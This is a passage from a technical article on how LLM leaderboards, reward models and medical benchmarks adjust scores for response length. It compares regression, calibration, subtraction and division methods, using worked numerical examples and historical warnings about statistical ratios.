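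According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard dropped style control as its default in August 2025 and went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. This difference is a good reason not to use a length slope estimated in another setting.

In May 2026, Arena added two more terms to several leaderboards after it began counting votes from battles inside ordinary chats. One corrects for voters favouring the response on the left, and the other for an advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. These terms enter the regression in the same way as length. Unlike length, though, a response's position on the screen isn't something the model produces, so correcting for it doesn't remove part of what the model did.

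### Showdown and MedArena

Two other leaderboards apply the same kind of regression to votes from different groups of people. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard whose voters compare responses during their own conversations. Responses 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These are raw rates, so they include any tendency for better models to write more.

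Scale AI uses plain differences in token count, number of markdown elements and loading time. When it adjusted for length alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1 rose from joint second to joint first. A model's rank on Showdown is one more than the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Ties are therefore common, and a rank can change because an interval widens or narrows.

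Surprisingly, users preferred responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a wait with deeper thought, but concedes that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. One possible explanation is that models that reason for longer sometimes write better answers. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second to seventh. If the extra reasoning improved its answers, the adjustment may have penalized the model for that improvement.

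*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical leaderboard on which 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes by November 2025. The answers they preferred had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others, a statistically significant difference. But in a regression that also included the models' strengths and the answers' headers, lists, bold text and citations, the coefficient for length was only 0.118 and not significant. The models' ratings with and without these controls had a correlation of 0.96.

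Wu and colleagues conclude that length doesn't contribute meaningfully to clinicians' preferences once other factors are controlled for. This could be partly because the models clinicians liked also wrote more. Comparing preferred answers with rejected ones mixes differences between models with differences among each model's own answers, as the pooled slope did in the worked example. However, the 95% confidence interval for the length coefficient runs from −0.073 to 0.322, which includes Arena's estimate of 0.249 for a similarly constructed feature, so we can't conclude from these votes that clinicians care less about length than the general public does.

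Individual models can still change noticeably in rank or rating despite the high correlation. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first to third after the adjustment, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 50 points, though it stayed near the bottom. Both changes are uncertain because most ratings have margins of error of around 50 points.

| Leaderboard | Who scores | Length feature | Length slope | Other controls |
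|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | AI judge | Difference, flattened by tanh | One per model | Instruction difficulty |
| Arena | Public | Difference divided by sum | Shared | Markdown |
| Showdown | Users of Scale AI's chat application | Plain difference | Shared | Markdown, loading time, which model the user was already talking to |
| MedArena | Clinicians | Difference divided by sum | Shared | Markdown, citations |

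### Two reasons for the same regression

Dubois and colleagues and LMSYS use almost the same equation but justify it differently. Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, so removing the length term leaves the model's direct effect on the judge's preference. LMSYS calls length a confounder and expects the adjusted strength to be closer to a model's "intrinsic ability".

Whether length is called a confounder or a mediator affects how readers should treat the unadjusted ranking. If length were a confounder, the unadjusted ranking would be wrong. Since it is a mediator, both rankings can be right, because the unadjusted ranking compares responses as users receive them and the adjusted ranking compares hypothetical responses of equal length. Treating length as a mediator also suits LMSYS's aim of finding out how much of a score comes from substance and how much from style. Dubois and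 colleagues are not entirely consistent either, and sometimes call length a confounder in the same paper that calls it a mediator.

Arena picks the models in a battle at random, which makes the comparison between them fair, but it does not randomise the lengths of their responses. Treating length as a mediator therefore requires accounting for anything that affects both the length of a response and its score, because such factors can distort the length slope. LMSYS gives the example of a step-by-step explanation for a reasoning question, which makes an answer both longer and better, and proposed randomised trials to measure the effect of length properly.

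To compare the models at 2,500 characters, the regression matches A's longer responses with B's shorter ones. In the original worked example, both groups average 1,750 characters of needed text and 750 of surplus, so the gap of 4 reflects only B's other qualities.

Now suppose that all of B's extra 1,000 characters were needed text. B would average 59 points, the length slope would still be 2, and the adjusted gap would be 9 − 2 = 7. That is the correct gap between responses that happen to have the same length. But if B had to cut 1,000 characters of needed text to match A's average length, its lead would be 4. The adjusted gap is 3 points larger because, at 2,500 characters, B's responses would have 500 more needed characters than A's and 500 fewer surplus ones. A model's score at another length depends on which text it adds or removes, and that can't be determined from total length alone.

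### Splitting the prompts by which response is longer

A simpler way to control for length is to split the prompts by whether the model's response is longer or shorter than the baseline's, then take the unweighted average of the two groups' win rates. This length-balanced win rate requires no assumption about the shape of the length effect.

Suppose a model writes the longer response on 700 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and wins 60% of those, but wins only 30% of the other 105. Its raw win rate is 56%, because most of the prompts are in the first group. Its length-balanced win rate, which weights the two groups equally, is 45%.

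In Dubois and colleagues' tests, this method reduced sensitivity to requests for brevity or detail to 15%, compared with 10% for the regression. The method raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena only from 0.94 to 0.95. The regression also did better than a length-normalised win rate, which had a correlation of 0.96.

The grouping controls length only loosely. One response might be 5% longer than the baseline's and another three times as long, yet both count as "longer". Nutrition researchers have the same problem when they divide total energy into categories. The prompts in the two groups can also differ, since a model may write less than the baseline mainly on certain kinds of task, such as coding.

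The method also becomes unstable if one group is small, because that group still supplies half of the result. The standard error of the length-balanced win rate is about 2.4 percentage points with 105 prompts in the smaller group, but would be about 10 with only five. If the model's response is always longer, the length-balanced win rate is undefined.

### When lengths barely overlap or the slope differs

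When one model always writes more than the other, regression still produces an estimate of the score gap at equal length, which can hide the lack of evidence for it. Suppose one model's responses run from 1,000 to 2,000 characters and the other's from 4,000 to 5,000. An evaluator can estimate how length affects scores within each range, but neither model has a response of 3,000 characters, so estimating the gap at that length requires extending both regression lines beyond the data. Singhal and colleagues had this difficulty on WebGPT, where responses from before and after training had few lengths in common.

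AlpacaEval's formula can adjust poorly for length when a model's responses are consistently much longer than the baseline's. Suppose they are on average 1,000 characters longer, with a standard deviation of 250. Dividing by the standard deviation gives values centred on 4, and tanh maps nearly all of them to between 0.96 and 1. The length feature is then almost the same for every prompt, so the regression can't separate the effect of length from the strength of the model. The penalty on $\phi_{m,b}$ keeps the length coefficient small, so the regression attributes most of the advantage to the model. The adjusted win rate would be close to the raw one, even if the judge strongly preferred longer responses.

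A shared slope avoids this problem because other pairs of models provide the missing information. On Arena, battles between models with similar response lengths help to estimate the coefficient for all models. But a shared slope assumes that length affects every model's score in the same way, which may be false. For example, extra words from a strong model might add useful detail while extra words from a weak one add repetition.

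If the slopes differ, the score gap between two models at equal length depends on which length is chosen. In the worked example, models A and B had average scores of 50 and 56 and average lengths of 2,000 and 3,000 characters. Suppose that another 1,000 characters adds 2 points for A and 4 for B.

| Length of both responses | A's score | B's score | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 characters | 48 | 48 | 0 |
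| 2,000 characters | 50 | 52 | 2 |
| 3,000 characters | 52 | 56 | 4 |
| 4,000 characters | 54 | 60 | 6 |

If A and B give equally many responses and their lengths vary equally, a regression with one shared slope estimates the slope at 3 and B's lead at 3 points. That lead is correct only at 2,500 characters. Below 1,000 characters, A would be ahead.

Giving each model its own slope fixes this problem in an ordinary regression on scores, provided the evaluator states the length at which the comparison applies. AlpacaEval also fits separate coefficients, but its formula uses only the difference between the two responses' lengths, so its result is the same whether both have 200 characters or 4,000. If one model is better at short answers and the other at long ones, the adjusted win rate averages over the two cases.

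## Subtracting the expected effect of length from each score

The covariate model compares whole models, and fitting it requires knowing which model wrote each response. It doesn't help someone pick the best of 16 drafts, filter training examples or score one answer from an unknown source. These tasks need an adjusted score for every response. One method estimates the typical score for a response of that length and subtracts it from the actual score. A simpler method subtracts a fixed number of points per character.

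Neither correction changes the scorer, so nobody has to collect new preference labels or retrain a reward model. An evaluator can also apply either one to old scores if the response lengths are known. The quality of the result depends mainly on where the estimate of length's effect comes from.

### Post-hoc reward calibration

Huang and colleagues presented their version, post-hoc reward calibration, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They treat each reward as the sum of two parts:

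$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(L_x)$$

Here $r(x)$ is the reward model's output for response $x$, $r^*(x)$ is the reward without length bias, and $b(L_x)$ is a bonus or penalty that depends only on the response's length. Since only $r(x)$ and the length are known, separating $r^*(x)$ from $b(L_x)$ requires assumptions. The most important is that true quality does not, on average, vary with length, so any systematic difference in reward between long and short responses must be bias. The method also requires enough responses at each length, and the bias must change gradually as length increases.

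The basic version subtracts the average reward of all responses of similar length from each response's reward. Suppose a 1,500-character response has a reward of 2.0 and a 700-character response has 1.5. If responses of about 1,500 characters average 1.2 and those of about 700 average 0.4, the calibrated rewards are 0.8 and 1.1, so the shorter response now scores higher.

It is hard to decide what counts as similar length. A narrow range contains few responses and gives a noisy average, while a wide one mixes responses with different bonuses. Huang and colleagues' second version, locally weighted regression, is less sensitive to this choice. For each response, it takes a fixed share of the dataset, those nearest in length, and fits a straight line to their rewards. Closer neighbours get more weight:

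$$w = \left(1 - \left(\frac{d}{d_{\max}}\right)^3\right)^3$$

In this formula, $d$ is the difference in length between a neighbour and the response, and $d_{\max}$ is that difference for the farthest neighbour. A neighbour half as far away as the farthest one has a weight of 0.67, and one nine-tenths as far away has a weight of 0.02. The expected reward is the height of the fitted line at the response's own length, and subtracting it from the response's original reward gives the calibrated reward. The procedure repeats the fit several times, giving less weight to rewards far from the line so that a few outliers don't distort it.

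Fitting a line helps most at the extremes of length. All the neighbours of the longest response are shorter than it is, so if rewards rise with length, their average would underestimate its expected reward. A sloping line can follow the trend. The calculation took only 30 seconds for 300,000 responses on a single processor.

### Three tests and a counterexample

Huang and colleagues first used RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model's benchmark score is the share of pairs it orders correctly, averaged over four categories. They calibrated 33 reward models and compared the results with those from a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character.

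| Correction | Mean gain in points | Largest gain | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 2.18 | 5.97 | −1.76 |
| Local average | 2.29 | 8.34 | −2.73 |
| Locally weighted regression | 2.93 | 9.01 | −1.03 |
| Fixed penalty, then locally weighted regression | 3.11 | 9.22 | −1.02 |

The paper's headline gain of 3.11 points comes from the last row. In theory, the last two rows should be identical, because subtracting a locally fitted line cancels any straight-line penalty subtracted beforehand. The extra 0.18 points may therefore reflect an implementation detail.

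RewardBench also suits corrections that favour short responses, since always choosing the shorter one gives 60% accuracy overall and 90% in the hardest chat category. Huang and colleagues varied how much of the estimated bias they subtracted, and the mean gain from locally weighted regression peaked at 3.14 points when they subtracted 1.4 times the estimate. If quality were unrelated to length on this benchmark, the peak should have been close to 1 times the estimate. The method does improve results on RewardBench, but this is weak evidence that it recovers true quality.

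The evidence that calibration adapts to the scorer is stronger. Calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.29 to 0.02, while the fixed penalty reduced it only to 0.21. Calibration also changed few verdicts for reward models that already had little length preference.

In the second test, Huang and colleagues used eight reward models with a strong length bias to rank the 184 language models on AlpacaEval. They compared these rankings with two from Chatbot Arena, one based on ordinary votes and one on votes adjusted for length. Dubois and colleagues' tests lacked the comparison with adjusted votes. The table shows the Spearman correlations before and after correction for three of the reward models and for AlpacaEval's own judge.

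| Scorer and correction | Ordinary votes | Length-adjusted votes |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, calibrated | 0.906, 0.951 | 0.869, 0.961 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward, calibrated | 0.905, 0.882 | 0.898, 0.907 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B, calibrated | 0.868, 0.822 | 0.843, 0.868 |
| GPT-4 Turbo judge, calibrated | 0.944, 0.947 | 0.917, 0.965 |
| GPT-4 Turbo judge, AlpacaEval's regression | 0.944, 0.953 | 0.917, 0.969 |

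Calibration with locally weighted regression brought all eight reward models closer to the length-adjusted votes, but only six of them closer to the ordinary votes. A working length correction should produce this pattern. The last row also supports the covariate model, since AlpacaEval's regression improved agreement with the length-adjusted votes much more than with the ordinary ones.

The fixed penalty did badly on some reward models because reward models use different scales. Eurus-RM-7B produces rewards in the hundreds, so subtracting one point per 1,000 characters did not change its rankings. For InternLM2-7B-Reward, the same penalty was far too large and lowered the correlation with ordinary votes from 0.905 to 0.641.

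The third test used calibrated rewards for training. Huang and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best and worst of five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained a small language model to prefer the best. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the reward model FsfairX, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 41.8% with the original rewards, 50.0% with the fixed penalty and 51.4% with calibration. Calibration beat the fixed penalty by between 1.4 and 4.2 points in all four combinations of language model and reward model tested, though in three of them the fixed penalty alone achieved most of the improvement. Training lowered the same Llama model's average score on eight other benchmarks from 62.7 to 60.5 with the original rewards and to 61.9 with calibrated ones.

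*CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which such corrections do harm. It tested process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution, by having them choose the best of 16 solutions. Two of the methods it compared, uniform average and locally weighted regression, appear to be Huang and colleagues'. Both lowered accuracy in all six tests. For solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct to problems from the MATH500 benchmark, accuracy fell from 44.8% to 40.4% and 39.0%. One likely reason is that length and quality are related here. Zheng and colleagues point out that very short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning. Removing every association between length and reward would then discard useful information about which steps are correct.

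### How a pooled slope shrinks the gap between models

The assumption that quality is unrelated to length also causes errors when comparing models. If the better model writes longer responses, calibration treats part of its quality as length bias. Least-squares algebra gives the size of this error when there are two models and a single straight line predicts score from length.

Let $c_1$ be model B's lead at equal length and $c_2$ the length slope, both from the covariate model. Let $D$ be how much longer B's responses are on average, and $p$ the share of all responses that B wrote. A regression on length alone has the slope

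$$b = c_2 + c_1 \frac{p(1-p)D}{\mathrm{Var}(L)}$$

The second term is B's advantage at equal length leaking into the length slope. The raw gap is $c_1 + c_2 D$, and subtracting the predicted effect of length removes $bD$ from it:

$$c_1 + c_2 D - bD = c_1\left(1 - \frac{p(1-p)D^2}{\mathrm{Var}(L)}\right) = c_1(1 - r^2)$$

The quantity $p(1-p)D^2$ is the variance in length due to the difference between the two models' averages, so $r^2$ is the share of all length variance that lies between models. In the worked example, this share is 0.25 out of 1.0, and the formula gives $4 \times 0.75 = 3$, the gap the residual method produced.

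The method makes no error if the models' responses are equally long on average. If three-quarters of the variance lay between the models, it would report only 1 of the 4 points, and collecting more responses wouldn't help. The underestimate is largest when the models differ most in length, which is when an evaluator most needs the adjustment. With only two models, $1 - r^2$ can't be negative, so a pooled line can hide a lead at equal length but can't reverse it.

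With more than two models, the pooled slope becomes $c_2 + r^2 g$, where $g$ is the slope of a line relating the models' equal-length scores to their average lengths. Suppose $r^2$ is 0.25 and $g$ is 4 points per 1,000 characters, because the better models in the pool tend to write more. The pooled slope is then too steep by 1 point per 1,000 characters. If two equally good models' responses differ by 1,000 characters on average, the adjustment would put the wordier model one point behind. Adding models to the pool can change $r^2$ and $g$, and therefore the adjusted scores of models already there.

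The error seems to have been small in Huang and colleagues' test with 184 models. They also applied AlpacaEval's regression, which accounts for which model wrote each response, to the eight reward models. The resulting correlations with the length-adjusted votes were within 0.03 of those from locally weighted regression for all eight. But a rank correlation across many models could easily fail to reveal an error of a point or two in the gap between a particular pair.

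Subtraction itself does not cause the error. In the worked example, the slope within each model is 2 points per 1,000 characters, and subtracting at that rate from every response's score gives the correct gap of 4. So an evaluator who knows which model wrote each response can estimate the slope within models and still publish a score for each response. However, differences between prompts can distort this slope.

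### Estimating the slope by experiment

An experiment can rule out these differences between prompts and between models. The evaluator asks one model the same questions several times, with instructions to be brief or detailed, and measures how the score changes with length. Two medical benchmarks from 2026 correct their scores this way.

OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, released in April, scores each answer $s$ from 0 to 1 against criteria written by physicians and adjusts it for its length $L$ in characters:

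$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - 0.0000294\,(L - 2{,}000)$$

On a 100-point scale, a 4,000-character answer loses 5.9 points and a 1,000-character answer gains 2.9. HealthBench Professional estimated the relationship between score and length from answers written at different levels of verbosity, according to Zhao and colleagues, who drew on this approach for their own benchmark.

Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, Med Evidence Bench, dates from November. Its two open-ended parts contain standardised scenarios, which state the clinical question, and real-world scenarios, which present a laboratory report and leave the model to find the problem. Two models gave concise, default and detailed answers. For each model and type of scenario, the researchers fitted a line through the three average lengths and scores. The table gives the increase in score (on a scale from 0 to 1) per 1,000 characters, with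 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Standardised scenarios | Real-world scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.079 (0.056 to 0.104) | 0.052 (0.033 to 0.071) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.042 (0.024 to 0.060) | 0.057 (0.033 to 0.083) |

They averaged the four slopes and applied the result, 0.058, to all ten models on the benchmark. The ranking on real-world scenarios stayed the same, and the rankings on standardised scenarios before and after adjustment had a correlation of 0.93. The order changed more when both types of scenario counted together. These are the top seven models:

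| Model | Mean length in characters | Score before and after | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 | 1,261 | 0.526, 0.531 | 1, 1 |
| OpenEvidence | 1,695 | 0.402, 0.385 | 2, 3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 1,088 | 0.397, 0.411 | 3, 2 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 2,277 | 0.359, 0.318 | 4, 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 889 | 0.345, 0.371 | 5, 4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 1,776 | 0.338, 0.319 | 6, 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,045 | 0.325, 0.341 | 7, 5 |

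Zhao and colleagues estimated the slope from two models and applied it to all ten, so they call the adjusted scores a sensitivity analysis and warn that the scores are not free of the influence of length. The slope also reflects changes in content, since a more detailed response may mention another abnormal result or name the guideline it relies on, and both earn points under the rubric.

The slope therefore depends on what kind of text the experiment adds to the answers. In the worked example, another 1,000 characters would raise the score by 5 points if all of it were needed, raise it by 2 if half were needed and half surplus, and lower it by 1 if all of it were surplus. Adjusting with these slopes would give B a lead of 1, 4 or 7 points, respectively.

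Zheng and colleagues did an experiment of the last kind, lengthening steps in mathematical solutions without changing their meaning, either by duplicating text or by having a language model reword them at greater length. The process reward model consistently scored the longer versions higher. A slope from this kind of experiment is suitable for removing a scorer's preference for wordiness. The slope from a request for more detail is better for predicting what score a model would get if it had to write more or less, provided that other models use extra space in the same way.

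### Whether one slope can serve every model and task

Of the two models that Zhao and colleagues tested on standardised scenarios, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score rose nearly twice as much per character as Qwen3.8-Max's, and the confidence intervals for the two slopes barely overlap. For an answer 1,000 characters above the reference length, the choice between these slopes changes the adjusted score by 0.037, whereas only 0.011 separated second place from fourth on those scenarios before adjustment.

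The differences between tasks are larger. LLM Reference, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists raw and adjusted scores on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations. The figures come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a safety report that accompanies the model. The website has similar entries for the full set of 5,000 conversations, on LLM Reference's *HealthBench* page, and for HealthBench Professional, where LLM Reference also includes a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Assuming that all three benchmarks use 2,000 characters as the reference length, the scores imply these slopes:

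| Benchmark and model | Raw score | Adjusted score | Mean length | Implied slope per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.4 | 57.7 | 3,618 | 2.9 points |
| HealthBench, top-ranked model | 55.6 | 57.0 | 1,764 | 5.9 points |
| HealthBench Hard, GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.1 | 33.1 | 1,751 | 8.0 points |

Rounding in the published scores makes the last two slopes uncertain by about 5% to 7%, and the exact coefficient for HealthBench Hard is 7.84 points. OpenAI deducts more than 2.5 times as much for the same extra text on HealthBench Hard as on HealthBench Professional. This may be because answers to hard questions leave more criteria unmet, so adding text can raise the score more.

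Slopes per character are also hard to compare across languages. Zhao and colleagues' slope is about twice HealthBench Professional's, but their questions and answers are in Chinese, where a character usually carries more meaning than an English letter, so some of the difference may come from the writing system.

KMed-31B, a medical model based on Google's open model Gemma 4, shows how much the slope can matter. The table compares its scores with those of three other models, all run without extended reasoning and graded by GPT-5 mini. These scores aren't comparable with OpenAI's own, which used a different grader.

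| Model | HealthBench Hard, raw and adjusted | HealthBench Professional, raw and adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.9, 25.3 | 50.2, 43.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6, 41.2 | 62.4, 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3, 32.0 | 67.9, 57.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0, 18.5 | 37.9, 34.2 |

The length adjustment moves KMed-31B from first to third on HealthBench Hard, and from 3 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol to 16 points behind. The sizes of the adjustments imply that KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700.

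Dividing KMed-31B's raw lead of 3.3 points by its roughly 2,450 extra characters gives a break-even slope of 1.3 points per 1,000 characters. Any steeper slope puts GPT-5.6 Sol ahead, and all three HealthBench slopes are at least twice as steep, so the order of these two models is fairly secure. The size of the gap is less certain. With HealthBench Professional's slope, GPT-5.6 Sol would lead by about 4 points instead of 16. KMed-31B's break-even slope against Claude Opus 5 is 2.7, so HealthBench Professional's slope would leave those two models almost tied.

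A single slope also becomes less reliable for very long answers. One intermediate training checkpoint of KMed-31B scored 56.2 on HealthBench Hard before adjustment and 3.8 after it, which implies answers of about 8,700 characters. That deduction is justified only if each additional 1,000 characters adds about 8 points all the way from 2,000 to 8,700 characters. In *MDIA*'s data, average rubric scores rose steeply up to about 3,000 characters and only slightly after that. If the benefit of extra text levels off like this, a straight-line correction subtracts more points than the text added.

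### What the reference length changes

When every model has the same slope, the reference length does not affect the gaps between their scores. Raising HealthBench Professional's reference from 2,000 to 3,000 characters would add 2.9 points to every model's score, changing only how adjusted scores compare with raw ones. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol gains points on HealthBench Hard because its answers average fewer than 2,000 characters. If the slopes differ, the gap between two models depends on the reference length, as it does in the covariate model.

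Limits on the adjusted score can also make the reference length matter. Zhao and colleagues replace negative adjusted scores with zero. On standardised scenarios, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro's answers averaged 1,030 characters above the reference length of 1,151, so its score should have fallen by 0.059. It fell by only 0.046, probably because some answers scored less than the full deduction. With a higher reference length, fewer answers would end up at zero, and the adjustment would lower wordy models' scores more relative to those of concise models.

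Zhao and colleagues set the reference length for each type of scenario at the median length of all ten models' ordinary answers. Recalculating it after adding wordier models would raise every model's score. HealthBench Professional avoids this with a fixed reference, but both formulas add points for every character below the reference, whatever the answer contains. Unless blank answers are exempt, one that earns nothing on the rubric would receive 5.9 points on HealthBench Professional and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard, where Gemma 4 31B's adjusted score was 18.5.

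## Dividing the score by length

An evaluator can divide a response's score by its length to get points per 1,000 characters, without fitting a regression to estimate how much length adds to a score or choosing a reference length. Subtraction requires that estimate, which ranged from about 3 to 8 points per 1,000 characters on OpenAI's medical benchmarks alone.

The ratio also measures how much value a reader gets per unit of text. Someone skimming dozens of summaries may care more about this than about the quality of any one summary. But evaluators run into problems when they treat the ratio as a score with the effect of length removed.

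### Ratios in use

In early 2024, AlpacaEval users suggested normalising its win rates by length. Dubois and colleagues tried several formulas, including plain division by length. The best one divided the raw win rate by a logistic function of the average difference in length between the model's responses and the baseline's. Asking models for more or less detail changed this length-normalised win rate by 15%, compared with 26% for the raw win rate and 10% for the regression. Its correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking was 0.96, also between those of the other two. These figures may slightly overstate how well the method works, because they come from the best of several formulas.

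The ratio did better than the regression in one test. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's responses to a few characters, leaving intact only those that compared well with baseline responses of similar length. The raw win rate was 3.7%. The regression raised it by 8.5 points and the ratio by only 3.6. The ratio scales the win rate, so a very low win rate tends to stay low.

But after the division, two models' win rates may not add up to 100%, and a single win rate can exceed 100%. Suppose the divisor is 1 at equal lengths, 1.4 for a model that writes more than its opponent, and 0.6 for the opponent. If the wordier model wins 60% of the time, its normalised win rate is 43% and its opponent's is 67%, which add up to 110%. If the opponent won 70% of the time instead, its normalised win rate would be 117%.

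Med Evidence Bench, the medical benchmark that Zhao and colleagues adjusted by subtraction, also has a measure of score density, which is the score multiplied by 2,000 and divided by the number of characters. They use it only to set marker sizes in a chart. The table applies the formula to the average scores and lengths of the top five models on real-world scenarios, with ranks in brackets.

| Model | Mean length in characters | Score | Score after subtraction | Score density |
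|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 2,178 | 0.447 (1) | 0.424 (1) | 0.410 (5) |
| Baichuan-M4 | 1,467 | 0.374 (2) | 0.386 (2) | 0.510 (2) |
| Kimi-K3 | 1,448 | 0.345 (3) | 0.358 (3) | 0.476 (3) |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,431 | 0.328 (4) | 0.344 (4) | 0.458 (4) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,217 | 0.313 (5) | 0.341 (5) | 0.514 (1) |

Division swaps the first and last models, while subtraction leaves the order unchanged. Subtraction would put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of OpenEvidence only if the slope were about 0.139 per 1,000 characters, more than twice the 0.058 that Zhao and colleagues measured.

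Developers also divide by length when they train language models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Its reward compares a response's probability under the model in training with its probability under the starting model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dropped the starting model and used the average log-probability per token:

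$$r = \beta \cdot \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the response, $p_i$ is the probability that the model in training gives to token $i$ after the prompt and the earlier tokens, and $\beta$ sets the scale. A log-probability is never above zero, so a sum of them usually falls as a response gets longer. For example, if a 100-token response has an average log-probability of −1.0 and a 200-token response has an average of −0.8, their sums are −100 and −160. The shorter response has the higher sum, but the longer one has the higher average.

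Division therefore removes a penalty on length here. Without division, training had to inflate the probabilities of long sequences to overcome that penalty whenever the preferred response was longer. When Meng and colleagues left out the division, their models produced long, repetitive text. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for one version of Mistral and from 32.1% to 19.1% for another. The correlation between average log-probability and length was 0.82 without the division and 0.34 with it. For DPO the correlation was 0.59, although its responses were no longer than SimPO's, so this correlation is a poor predictor of response length.

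Meng and colleagues also tested R-DPO, which adds a term for the difference in length to DPO instead of dividing by length. It scored 17.4% and 27.3% on the same two versions of Mistral, below SimPO both times. But SimPO also requires the preferred response to win by a set margin. Without that margin, SimPO scored 16.8% and 30.9%, so neither it nor R-DPO was consistently better. Later methods have extended SimPO without removing the division. *MDPO* (2025), a method for mathematical reasoning, builds on SimPO, and *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) generalises SimPO's training objective.

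### When division removes the effect of length

Suppose the expected score of a response of length $L$ is $a + bL$. Dividing by length gives

$$\frac{a + bL}{L} = \frac{a}{L} + b$$

The ratio is the same at every length only if the intercept $a$ is zero, meaning the score is proportional to length. If $a$ is positive, the ratio is higher for shorter responses.

In the worked example, $b$ is 2 points per 1,000 characters for both models, while $a$ is 46 for A and 50 for B.

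| Length in characters | A's score | B's score | A's points per 1,000 | B's points per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48 | 52 | 48.0 | 52.0 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 54 | 25.0 | 27.0 |
| 3,000 | 52 | 56 | 17.3 | 18.7 |
| 4,000 | 54 | 58 | 13.5 | 14.5 |

B has the higher ratio at every length, but A has the higher overall ratio, 25.0 to 18.7, because A's responses average 2,000 characters and B's average 3,000. The scorer in this example gives longer responses higher scores, and dividing by length overcorrects for this, so shorter responses get higher ratios.

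The Med Evidence Bench data can be used to check whether real scores are proportional to length. If they were, a model's score per 1,000 characters would equal the points it gains by writing 1,000 more characters.

| Model and type of scenario | Score per 1,000 characters | Measured gain per extra 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, standardised | 0.293 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, standardised | 0.271 | 0.042 |
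| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, real-world | 0.098 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, real-world | 0.103 | 0.057 |

Division overcorrects by a factor of nearly two on real-world scenarios and about four to six on standardised ones. The gains come from only a third of the scenarios, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large. A blank answer scores zero on these rubrics, so the true curve of score against length starts at the origin. But dividing by length works only if the score stays proportional to length over the whole range compared, and the curve probably rises steeply over the first few hundred characters and then flattens.

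Allison, Paultre and colleagues (1995), in *Statistical considerations regarding the use of ratios to adjust data*, set out the same condition for obesity research, where scientists often divide one body measurement by another. They also warned against relying on a significance test of the intercept. In their invented example of ten observations, the two variables were uncorrelated and the intercept was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.061), but the ratio had a correlation of −0.675 with its denominator. For AI scores, it is safer to check directly whether score per character still varies with length.

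Evaluators must also decide whether to divide before or after averaging. Suppose two responses each score 50, one with 1,000 characters and the other with 4,000. Their ratios are 50 and 12.5 points per 1,000 characters, which average 31.3. Dividing the total score by the total length gives 20, the rate for someone who reads both responses. Averaging the separate ratios gives short responses more influence, and their ratios are also the noisiest. A 2-point scoring error changes the ratio by 10 for a 200-character response but by only 0.5 for a 4,000-character one.

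### Warnings about ratios since 1897

Karl Pearson's 1897 paper concerned ratios that share a denominator. G. Udny Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, illustrates the problem with such ratios using measurements of three bones, grouped in threes at random. The lengths are unrelated, but dividing two of them by the third produces ratios with a correlation of about 0.5, because both ratios tend to be high when the third bone is short.

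This can mislead an evaluator who divides both an AI judge's scores and human ratings by length and then checks whether they agree. If the two sets of scores are unrelated to each other and to length, and the standard deviation is 10% of the mean for each set and 30% for length, Pearson's approximation gives a correlation of 0.9 between the divided scores. Allison and colleagues show a similar problem with invented diet data, in which fat and sugar intake are unrelated at a fixed number of calories, but the percentages of calories from fat and from sugar are strongly correlated.

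Yule thought such correlations were misleading only in some cases. According to *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, this depends on whether the causes under study directly determine the ratios or the absolute measurements. Raters marking concision, for example, may be directly judging something close to a ratio.

Tanner (1949), in *The Construction of Normal Standards for Cardiac Output in Man*, showed how a ratio can make healthy people look ill. Doctors judged how much blood a heart pumped by dividing it by the patient's weight or surface area. Tanner measured 50 healthy young men and fitted a line for stroke volume, the amount of blood pumped per beat:

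$$\text{stroke volume (ml)} = 0.32 \times \text{weight (kg)} + 79.5$$

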